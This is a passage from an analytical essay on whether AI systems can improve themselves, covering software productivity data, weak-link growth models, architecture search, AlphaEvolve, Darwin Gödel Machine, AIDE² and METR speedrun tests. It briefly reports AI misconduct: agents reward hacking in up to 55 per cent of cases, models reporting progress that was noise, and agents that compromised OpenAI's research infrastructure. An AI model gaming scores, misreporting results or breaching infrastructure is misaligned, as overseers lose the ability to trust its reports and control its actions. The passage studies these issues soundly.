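These are mostly reasons why companies will want people involved, not proof that the work can't go on without them. The reasons also seem stronger for a bank's payment system than for code a laboratory uses in one experiment and then throws away.

For the tools that people have used so far, the evidence fits the sandwich well. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. This is the estimated effect of adopting autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together:

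| Measure | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions of a program) | 1.3 times |

Amdahl's law gives roughly this result if writing code was originally a quarter of the work behind a release and became 17 times faster. This is only a rough check, because more lines of code don't necessarily mean more finished work, and the newer agents also help with later stages. A release today may also contain more than one did in 2022, so counting releases may understate the gain.

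Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps has risen broadly since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people need longer to find them, and the data don't show which.

### More software and more programmers

Earlier tools produced real savings, but rarely by reducing the number of programmers. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the number of US programmers rose from almost none around 1950 to millions today. Bessen puts the number of US software developers at a record 2.5 million by February 2026.

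Employment grew because people bought much more software as it got cheaper. If demand had responded less, employment would have fallen. For example, if each developer produces 50 per cent more but customers want only 20 per cent more software, companies need a fifth fewer developers. Demand for software has been *elastic* (strongly responsive to price) for decades, with real output growing by about 9.3 per cent a year, much faster than output per developer.

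Demand can become less elastic over time. Bessen gives the example of textiles. Machines removed most of the labour from making cloth during the nineteenth century, and cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it. Employment in the industry grew for decades. By the mid-twentieth century people already had plenty of clothes, and lower prices no longer created many jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor see no sign of a similar limit on demand for software.

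Prices also change what people are willing to use. Brooks recalled that the buyer of a $2 million computer in 1960 could afford another $250,000 for a payroll program written to fit the company. By the 1980s an office computer cost $50,000, and its buyer could not afford a custom program at that price. Companies therefore bought standard packages and changed their payroll procedures to suit the software. Brooks considered the mass market for software its most important long-run trend, because a program with a thousand users in effect makes its developers a thousand times as productive.

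Coding agents may partly reverse that trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a survey from May and June 2026 in which 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with agents. The survey does not show how much money was involved or whether the homemade tools worked well. Over the longer period the paper covers, purchased software's share of US investment grew.

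Recent job figures are weaker than the record total suggests. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a study by two Federal Reserve economists, estimates that employment in coding-intensive jobs has been growing about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The estimate accounts for slower growth in the industries that employ coders, which suggests that the cause is specific to the occupation, but it does not prove that the cause was AI.

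Younger developers have fared worst. *Software Developer Jobs Have Dropped 20% Since 2022* (Batycka, 2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 per cent since late 2022, while it has risen by 6 to 12 per cent for those aged 30 and over. Job advertisements have recovered recently, but Indeed Hiring Lab found that senior roles accounted for 71 per cent of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026.

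The number of jobs officially classified as "computer programmer", a narrow category, has been falling for much longer. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 121,200 in 2024, the fewest since 1980 according to *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"*. The bureau expects the number to fall another 6 per cent by 2034.

Strong demand kept most programmers employed as their tools improved, but it doesn't explain why the tools failed to improve each other at a growing rate. Most companies used the hours they saved to do more work for paying customers. Even a company that devoted all those hours to improving its compiler would still have needed people to invent new ways of translating code.

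Demand can speed up a feedback loop, because sales pay for more staff and computers to build the next tool. Cunningham and colleagues' test treats the added staff and computers as outside inputs, so the resulting progress would not count as self-sustaining. An AI company can also put its savings back into research without waiting for customers to want more software.

### Weak links in the whole economy

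Economists apply a similar argument to all production. In Jones and Tonetti's model, making anything requires many tasks, and a large amount of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. A car factory with unlimited engines but only 100 windscreens can finish 100 cars. Tasks in short supply are called *weak links*.

The strength of the effect depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can replace another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

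(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

When σ is ½, the exponent is 1 and the formula becomes 1 / (1 − s), which is Amdahl's law when the accelerated work takes no time. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of US output, so infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which makes the gain smaller. Demirer and colleagues estimate a σ of 0.25 between AI output at one stage of software development and human effort at the next.

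The calculation holds the set of automated tasks fixed, but historically that set has grown. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and about four fifths by 2023. If no tasks had moved to machines after 1950, but the existing machines had improved just as fast, productivity growth would have been at least 87 per cent lower. Most of the benefit came from giving new tasks to machines, which then improved at those tasks faster than people would have.

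The exact percentage is uncertain. With a lower σ of 0.1, the loss falls to 57 per cent. The estimate also depends on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which Jones and Tonetti used to list the tasks and judge when each became automated. If automation happened only half as fast as ChatGPT judged, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and most of the result disappears.

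Their model of the future includes a feedback loop in which automation helps produce new ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines keep improving as fast as they have across private business, growth speeds up so slowly that incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent higher than they would be at today's growth rate. If all machines instead improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and incomes in the model become infinite before 2060.

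That explosion requires machines to take over the last weak links. If people must always do some essential tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 per cent a year. But in the slow version of their model, growth looks the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or people keep 3 per cent of the tasks for ever, so we could not tell from decades of moderate growth which outcome was coming.

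Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will come sooner than even the faster scenario assumes, and so forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. The historical data can't settle this because they describe machines that each did a limited set of tasks.

In AI research, the weak links include choosing what to study. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

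## Do programs that search for better AI keep improving?

Choosing what to study may be a weak link in AI research, but much of the work is smaller choices that a program can test, such as how many layers a neural network should have. In the 2010s researchers used *automated machine learning* to make some of these choices by searching for good model designs and training settings. Such a search produces an AI system, so it looked like a better candidate for a feedback loop than evolving an antenna did.

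### Networks that design networks

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple calculations. Somebody has to decide how many layers to use, how large to make them and how to connect them. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, gave this job to a second network, the controller:

1. The controller writes a description of a network, layer by layer.
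2. The computer builds that network and trains it to sort small pictures into ten categories.
3. The trained network sorts some new pictures, which gives an accuracy score.
4. The system adjusts the controller so that designs like the accurate ones become more likely.

The system trained 12,800 networks this way. It used 800 graphics processors and, according to a later Google paper, ran for 28 days. A single processor would have needed about 61 years. The best network got 3.65 per cent of the test pictures wrong, 0.09 percentage points less than a comparable network designed by humans.

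In May 2017 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented the work to developers as neural networks designing better neural networks. Later that year a follow-up, NASNet, beat the best published human designs by 1.2 percentage points on a much larger set of pictures. News outlets ran headlines saying that Google's AI had built an AI better than anything people had made.

That was roughly true of one round. But NASNet could only recognise pictures, not design networks, so it couldn't help with the next search.

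The search itself also mattered less than it seemed. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar (2019) picked designs at random from the same set of options that a leading search method used. On both of their benchmarks, one for images and one for text, the random picks did at least as well. Much of the success apparently came from the people who had chosen the options and excluded most of the bad designs. Dietterich had made a similar objection to Lenat's claims for AM.

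Architecture search produced useful results, such as compact networks for phones, and automatic tuning of training settings became routine. But architecture search didn't determine how fast the field advanced. Human researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and it was not among the designs these searches could choose from. Much of the later progress came from training transformers with far more data and computing power, and nobody can afford 12,800 training runs at that scale.

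*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions AutoML-Zero and the project behind Lion, a rule for adjusting a network during training. Both searched directly over programs instead of choosing from a menu of options. Searching this way allows more original results, but it brings back genetic programming's problem with useless random changes.

### When a language model proposes the changes

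Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that keeps the cycle of genetic programming but gets its changes from Gemini, Google's language model. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the steps:

1. A programmer writes instructions, a first working program and an evaluator.
2. The system picks some earlier programs and prompts from its database.
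3. A language model reads them and writes a modified program.
4. The computer compiles the new program, and the evaluator scores it.
5. The best correct programs go into the database. To preserve variety, the system can run several separate populations, or save the best program of each kind, such as the best short one.
6. The cycle repeats from step 2.

A language model can rewrite half a page of code and still produce something that runs, which AM could rarely do. The search therefore wastes far fewer candidates. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, reports that its similar system ShinkaEvolve solved complex optimisation problems with 150 samples, while Buontempo's FizzBuzz run went through about 300,000. The problems were too different for an exact comparison, but a search that needs only hundreds of candidates can use a much slower and more realistic evaluator.

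Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also reports that AlphaEvolve made a *kernel* (a small, heavily used piece of code) in Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut the model's training time by 1 per cent. By Amdahl's law, that kernel must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time.

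Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the algorithms behind these gains now run across critical parts of Google's infrastructure. The method also transfers well to new problems if someone supplies an evaluator for each one, which is typically the user's job according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). The individual discoveries transfer less well. For example, a faster way to multiply matrices does not help to schedule a data centre.

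This is also a feedback loop, because Gemini proposed a change that speeds up the training of later Geminis, but the effect is small. If training used to take 100 days, it now takes 99, and finishing a day early doesn't make the next Gemini better at proposing changes. Google could use the extra day for more training, which would improve the model slightly. Even if AlphaEvolve cut training time by another 1 per cent in each of ten rounds, the total reduction would be only about 10 per cent.

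### Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve improves other programs but does not change itself. Schmidhuber proposed applying genetic programming to itself, and later described a *Gödel machine*, which would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that a change was beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether a change is beneficial.

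Their system consists of a language model and a *harness*, the ordinary code that gives the model its instructions and tools. The model never changes, so the agent can improve only its harness. In each round:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent goes through the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark and proposes a new feature.
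3. It adds the feature to a copy of its code.
4. The copy attempts some of the benchmark's problems. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The experiment ran for 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from open-source software. The share of problems solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The improvements were fairly ordinary. For instance, the agent could now view a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, or make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best.

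Most of this improvement carried over to other language models. The harness from the SWE-bench run raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one in the experiment, from 19 to 59.5 per cent, and that of OpenAI's o3-mini from 23 to 33 per cent. Transfer between benchmarks was less even. The agent from the SWE-bench run doubled the starting score on Polyglot, but the agent from the Polyglot run raised the SWE-bench score only from 20 to 24.5 per cent.

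Zhang and colleagues tested whether better agents also made better changes by running a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting. This version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off and the full system overtook it. So in this experiment, earlier gains helped produce later ones.

This is still some way from acceleration. The system relied on the assumption that an agent good at fixing bugs is also good at redesigning agents, and people wrote the rules for choosing which agents to modify and which new versions to keep. The language model also limited how much any harness could do. By mid-2026, according to Anthropic, models had gone from solving a few per cent of SWE-bench to nearly all of it within two years. The gains from better models therefore soon exceeded those from the better harness.

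Later systems address some of these weaknesses. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges agents by how well their descendants perform. This comes closer to measuring the ability to improve. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the program in Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that makes the changes. Benchmarks remain a weak point. Sakana AI, which helped build the Darwin Gödel Machine, has seen self-modifications pass their benchmarks and then fail in deployment.

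### Eight days of AIDE²

The company Weco AI announced AIDE² on 14 July 2026 as the first experimental evidence that recursive self-improvement works, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026). Srikanth and colleagues, who built it, describe two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets a program, a score to raise and a fixed budget in dollars. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's harness, and the new version replaces the old one if it gets a better grade across a set of AI research tasks.

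Two precautions make the grade more trustworthy. The grade comes from data that the inner agent never gets, so the agent can't tailor its answers to that data. Every version also has the same budget, so a higher grade has to come from a better method.

In eight days without human help, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which people spent two years developing, scored 0.749. In two further complete runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

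Weco's production agent, built over two years, did the rewriting during the eight-day run, so the result does not show that eight days of self-improvement beat two years of engineering. The improved agent never took over the rewriting. The seven successes came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the gaps between them show no sign of shrinking.

The rewrites were sensible. The starting agent always built on its best program so far. The final agent divided its attempts among five strategies, such as "conservative" and "ensemble", according to how well each had done. After every five steps, it also tried a different strategy on the best program. It sent the language model a short summary instead of the full history, which made the typical prompt about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. One new rule was meant to avoid picking programs that scored well by luck, but it never changed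 a choice, much like the useless code that accumulated in genetic programming.

Srikanth and colleagues tested the rewritten agents on four benchmarks not used in the selection, and the final agent matched or beat the production agent on all of them. One task, unlike any of the selection tasks, was to improve a weather-forecasting model. The rewritten agents found nearly the same large improvement on every run, while the production agent found a comparable one on at most one run in three. But later versions were not always better. The agent from step 47 beat the final one on two of the four benchmarks.

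The final agent also cheated less. The researchers tested this by having agents speed up small pieces of code in isolation, then putting the results into real training programs to see how much of the gain survived. The rate of reward hacking was 55 per cent for the starting agent, 39 per cent for the production agent and 32 per cent for the final agent. The test had 38 cases, so the final and production agents differed by about three. Once, when the scoring program for a task was faulty, the new agent repaired it instead of exploiting it, unlike the Eurisko rule that credited itself with other rules' discoveries.

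Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether an improved agent was better at making the next improvement, which they call the *ignition test*. They ran the outer loop six times for 50 steps each, starting every run with the agent from step 47. That agent did the rewriting in three runs, and the production agent did it in the other three.

| Agent doing the rewriting | Average final grade | Steps to reach roughly its final level |
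|---|---|---|
| Agent from step 47 | 0.780 | About 20 |
| Production agent | 0.782 | About 40 |

The improved agent may have been faster, but it got no further. Three runs each are too few to be sure of either finding, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. More runs would have been too expensive. Lenat had the same difficulty with Eurisko's rules for finding rules.

A September 2026 survey of the field by 虎嗅网 found insufficient public evidence that any system had passed the ignition test. Systems continue to set new records. For example, Amazon reports that an automated research system from Recursive, a start-up that uses Amazon's cloud, beat a two-year human leaderboard record. But such records don't show that a system has passed the test, because they measure what the search produced and the test is about the program doing the searching.

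### A 52-fold gain and a 1 per cent gain

Companies and outside researchers also measure how much a model can improve a single fixed target. Anthropic gives every new model the same test. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

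That is an enormous improvement in one year, but it does not mean AI research now goes 52 times as fast. If a person can make the original code four times as fast in a day, the code leaves a lot of room for improvement. Every model also starts from that original version, so the test does not show whether one model's gains make it easier for the next model to improve the code.

Code that many people have already worked on is much harder to improve. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. METR (2026) classified all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026, in which 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. People found some deep ideas, including a training method called Muon that has since been used in much larger models. But shallow and moderate ideas,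 such as switching to a newly released software library, together accounted for a 21-fold speedup, and the deeper ones supplied the remaining factor of about 1.5.

Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. None of the four ideas was deep, though one agent noticed that the program had been ignoring a setting for months. METR warns against concluding that agents have shallower ideas than people, because most recent human contributions were no deeper.

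In July, METR (2026) reported a test of six models working on the contest as agents, without human help. Each model started from record 78 and could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 per cent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, reported progress that turned out to be noise.

The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 per cent of the ideas from the two best models. One was a real discovery, a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 found by timing each step. Most of the others were "fiddling with knobs", and a few changes fitted the contest's target so closely that they would be useless elsewhere.

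For comparison, METR estimates that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1 per cent improvement. This rough figure is based on interviews with two contributors and a language model's estimates. It apparently stayed about the same while people cut the record from 3 minutes to 1.5, whereas the agents' returns flattened out after gains worth a few thousand dollars of human work. METR thinks its set-up wasted money on experiments, but doubts that the agents would have found much more with a cheaper one.

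A third example, *autoresearch* by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, falls in between. The project's agent spent two days on training code that Karpathy had already tuned by hand. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20.

| Target | Earlier human work | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training code | A person could still make it 4 times as fast in a day | 52 times as fast |
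| Karpathy's training code | One expert's tuning | About 11% |
| NanoGPT speedrun | 78 records in a public contest | 1 to 1.5% |

The models and budgets differed, so the table only suggests a pattern, and it has exceptions, such as the TTT-Discover system, which made one kernel more than 15 per cent faster than the best human version. Still, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no clear acceleration by August in seven public records of software optimisation, including the NanoGPT contest and the strength of the chess program Stockfish. In the same period, reports of security flaws in software rose sharply. METR calls the contrast a puzzle and notes that AI companies may be making unpublished optimisations.

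### Apples within reach

Cunningham and Shetty, two METR researchers, offer an explanation. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can eventually reach every apple. An agent picks faster and more cheaply, but only up to a certain height. If λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, the share still on the tree is

λ × e^(−h − a) + (1 − λ) × e^(−h),

where h is the amount of human effort and a the amount of agent effort, each multiplied by how fast that kind of picker finds apples. The first term counts the low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts the high ones, which only people can.

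Suppose a tree has 100 apples, 60 of them low. Each month, people pick half of the remaining apples, while an agent picks 90 per cent of the remaining low ones.

| Months of work | Apples left, people only | Apples left, agent only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 46 |
| 2 | 25 | 41 |
| 3 | 13 | 40 |

The agent is ahead after one month but has almost stopped after two. A second agent of the same kind would add almost nothing, while a second month of human work still adds a lot. The agent picks 54 apples in its first month on a fresh tree, but only about 7 if people have already worked on the tree for three months. These results fit both the quick gains on fresh code and the flattening on NanoGPT.

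In most economic models of AI research, better AI permanently raises the rate of progress. In this one, each new AI model causes a single jump. Once the agent has found the easy improvements, people go on halving what remains every month, at the same rate as before. A more capable model then finds harder improvements, causing another jump. Cunningham and Shetty put the size of a jump in March 2026 at between a week and a month of professional work. If releases are frequent, the jumps could look like smooth progress.

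The rise from 3-fold to 52-fold in Anthropic's test seems to come from more capable models attempting the same task. Much of that added capability came from outside the test, through human research and the computing power used to train the newer models. For the process to sustain itself, the improvements that one generation finds would have to make the next generation more capable, and by a larger amount each time. Cunningham and Shetty express this in terms of an agent's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Growth becomes explosive if each doubling of the time horizon leads to more than one doubling in the next generation. Whether that happens depends on how many useful improvements remain just beyond what current models can find.

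The model simplifies a good deal, as its makers acknowledge. It leaves out the help AI gives people, and it assumes the tree never changes, while in practice a discovery like Muon creates new settings for agents to tune. Both factors would make AI more useful than the table suggests. The model also leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which would make AI less useful.

Some parts of AI research probably have many more easy improvements than others. Cunningham and Shetty expect plenty in prompts and harnesses, because an agent can try a change cheaply and quickly see whether it works. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² both worked on harnesses and did not change the language model. Cunningham and Shetty expect fewer easy improvements in *pre-training*, the first and largest stage of building a language model, where METR points out that testing an idea at full size can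 take millions of dollars of computing.

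## Can models choose the work and check the results?

AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² all started with a goal and a score supplied by people. People had to decide what to ask for, the step where fourth-generation languages and program synthesis ran into trouble, and make sure that a high score meant a good result. Language models can now do part of both jobs.

### Vaguer requests

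Anthropic describes three levels of responsibility that its employees move through. A new engineer gets a task, such as fixing a broken export button. A more experienced engineer gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows under heavy load, and has to work out the method. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on, such as what the team should build next quarter.

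Claude now does much of the work at the second level. Anthropic's staff give it coding tasks, and in the most open-ended ones the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of these in May 2026, up from 26 per cent six months earlier. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little more than some text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates a person would have needed two to three days.

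Rich and Waters saw no hint in 1992 of a system that could handle such a brief request. But this request could be brief partly because nobody had to explain what success meant. Everyone wanted the crashes to stop, and Claude could check each guess by running a job. By contrast, Claude couldn't find out what a bank wants from its cash machines by running experiments on a computer.

The 76 per cent also depends on the grader, another Claude model that reads each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. The mix of work can change too, as engineers learn which tasks are worth handing over.

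OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests that agents need more help. Success rates on its researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, but among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. Anthropic's judge would presumably not have counted many of those as successes, so the two companies' success rates are not comparable.

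### Picking the next step

Finding the cause of a crash takes many small decisions about what to try next. Anthropic tested how well its models make such decisions, using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems.

1. Anthropic found 129 moments where the researcher took a detour, meaning a direction that led the session off course before it eventually recovered.
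2. It showed a model only the work up to that moment and asked what the model would do next.
3. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the researcher or the model had the better idea.

Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time.

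Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher was wrong, and almost any competent adviser does well in such a comparison, so the result doesn't show that Claude now has better research judgement than the people who build it. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

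An example shows how much the selection matters. Suppose a researcher and an adviser each make a good choice 70 per cent of the time, independently of each other, and the judge tosses a coin if both choices are good or both are bad. When the researcher has chosen badly, the adviser wins outright 70 per cent of the time and wins half of the ties, for a total of 85 per cent. When the researcher has chosen well, the adviser can win only on a coin toss.

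| Share of comparisons won | Researcher went astray | Researcher chose well |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good adviser (invented example) | 85% | 35% |
| Claude | 64% | About 20% |

So an adviser no better than the researcher could score very well in the first column and poorly in the second. Combining Claude's two results requires knowing how often researchers go astray. If every moment belonged to one of the two kinds, Claude would win more than half of all comparisons only if researchers went astray about two thirds of the time. That seems unlikely for professionals, though the calculation is rough because Anthropic gives the 20 per cent as a single figure for all the models it tested.

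Anthropic uses the researcher's choice as a fixed standard for comparing models and does not present the test as a fair contest. How the moments were selected does little harm to that comparison, because every model faced the same 129. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent in about five months is decent evidence that the models' judgement is improving. The second set of moments was a check on the judge. If the judge simply rated anything Claude wrote more highly, the models would have done well there too. A smaller bias is still possible.

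A model that is worse than a researcher on average can also be useful as a second opinion. But the researcher has to recognise when the model's suggestion is better without knowing how the session will end, which the judge did know. The test also stops after one step, so it didn't require the models to notice a wrong turn and find a way back, which all the researchers in the first set eventually did.

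### A research project with a fixed score

In April 2026 Anthropic published a more ambitious test, in which a team of Claude agents ran a whole research project. The agents studied *weak-to-strong supervision*, or whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters for safety because people may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The project had a natural scale, running from the weak model's own performance to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60 on a test and the strong one could score 80, a method that gets the strong model to 70 using only the weak model's supervision has recovered half of the gap.

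Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent. In the invented example, the researchers would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, and shared their findings with each other.

The agents worked for 800 hours in total, though, about ten times as long as two people work in a week, so the result does not show how far the two researchers would have got with ten weeks. The computing cost about $18,000, or $22.50 for each hour of the agents' work. At that price, a company can buy a lot of this kind of research for less than many researchers earn in two months.

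People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Clark adds in *Automating AI Research* that a researcher gave the agents an initial direction. The methods the agents found did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. This is a serious limitation, because a way of supervising small experimental models is mostly of interest if it also works on large ones. The agents optimised for the score, which only measured how well a method worked on the small models.

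Agents do not always beat humans, even when the score is clear. In another test, PostTrainBench, an agent gets a small language model that has been through only the first stage of training, and must train it further to raise its score on a particular benchmark. By April 2026 the best agents averaged 25 to 28 per cent, against 51 per cent for the versions released by the small models' own developers. The developers presumably had far more time and computing power, so this comparison favours the humans, just as the 800 hours favoured the agents.

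### Who sets the agenda

Later figures from both companies show agents doing larger pieces of research. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's model research and development in August 2026, up from zero in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task if Claude can do most of the work from start to finish from a high-level prompt, with a person supervising. About 90 per cent of the work involved at least "collaboration", in which Claude does large chunks under close direction.

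The 26 per cent figure is a good measure of how much detail people can now leave out of a request. It does not measure how often Claude decides what the request should be, since somebody still writes the high-level prompt. Anthropic did the classification itself, but its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to have several outside organisations monitor such figures.

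OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. As with a human intern, somebody else defines the tasks. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

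OpenAI also sorted its researchers' use of coding agents into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Use grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Share of written output is a weak measure of how much planning the agents do, because a decision to switch experiments can be written in one short sentence, while the code for the new experiment may run to thousands of lines. Planning would be a small share of a human researcher's written output too.

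In the company's own, more informative description, people still set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Some of this may be policy, since a company might want people to decide whether to release a powerful model even if an AI could decide just as well. So people's role here doesn't prove that models can't make these choices.

### Reading what the agents write

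Even if people make all the large decisions, they also have to check the agents' work, and the amount of it has grown very quickly. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day that a person worked, which is more than anyone can read in full while also doing their own work. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering that month.

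Anthropic's engineers traditionally read each other's changes before adding them to the shared codebase. Claude increased the amount of code so much that human review became a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would suggest.

Working fast can also leave people understanding their own projects less well. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Someone in that position would struggle to judge whether a change is correct.

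Anthropic responded by automating part of the checking. A Claude reviewer now looks for bugs, security flaws and other defects in every proposed change. The company tested the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

These were bugs that skilled engineers had missed, so catching a third of them is impressive, but two thirds still got through. Suppose a team that used to release ten serious bugs a month now writes three times as much code of the same quality. If the automated reviewer catches a third of the bugs that people miss, the team releases 20 a month. The reviewer has to improve about as fast as the output grows to keep the number of released bugs constant. Anthropic's figure also leaves out false alarms, which take people time to investigate.

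The author and reviewer of a change are also now often versions of the same model. Two people with different training tend to miss different things, but if Claude misunderstands the purpose of a change when writing it, a Claude reviewer may well misunderstand it the same way. Anthropic credits its engineers with writing the code in the old incidents, so the result is not a good guide to how well Claude catches Claude's mistakes.

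Companies have to check what agents do as well as what they write. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while some other research continued. Weak supervision had let the agents work quickly for a while, but the company then had to pause this work and build better controls.

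### Passing the tests

Software developers often check code with automatic tests, because a computer can run thousands of them. In SWE-bench, the collection of real bugs used in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, a model's change counts as correct if it passes the tests for that bug. By spring 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was scoring 93.9 per cent, according to Clark.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares SWE-bench's tests with the judgement of software maintainers. (To *merge* a PR, or pull request, is to accept it into the project.) METR had four active maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 changes by AI models as they would in real life, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change.

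Maintainers disagree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers would have accepted only 68 per cent of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model whose changes were accepted 34 per cent of the time would score 50 per cent.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or did not fix the bug at all.

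Each model in the study had one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and a chance to revise, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. But the maintainers also ignored the usual requirement that a change come with its own tests, which made the task easier for the models. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Anthropic's staff mostly rated Claude's code as worse than human code at that time and about equal by mid-2026, so a repeat of the study would probably find a smaller gap.

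SWE-bench has other weaknesses as a measure of progress. Epoch AI points out that the version METR used mostly tests simple bug fixes in a few well-known projects, and that models may have seen the solutions during training. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint in February 2026. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated AI research.

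### How a flawed score produces false progress

An imperfect test can be good enough for occasional use and still fail when a system searches hard for anything that passes it.

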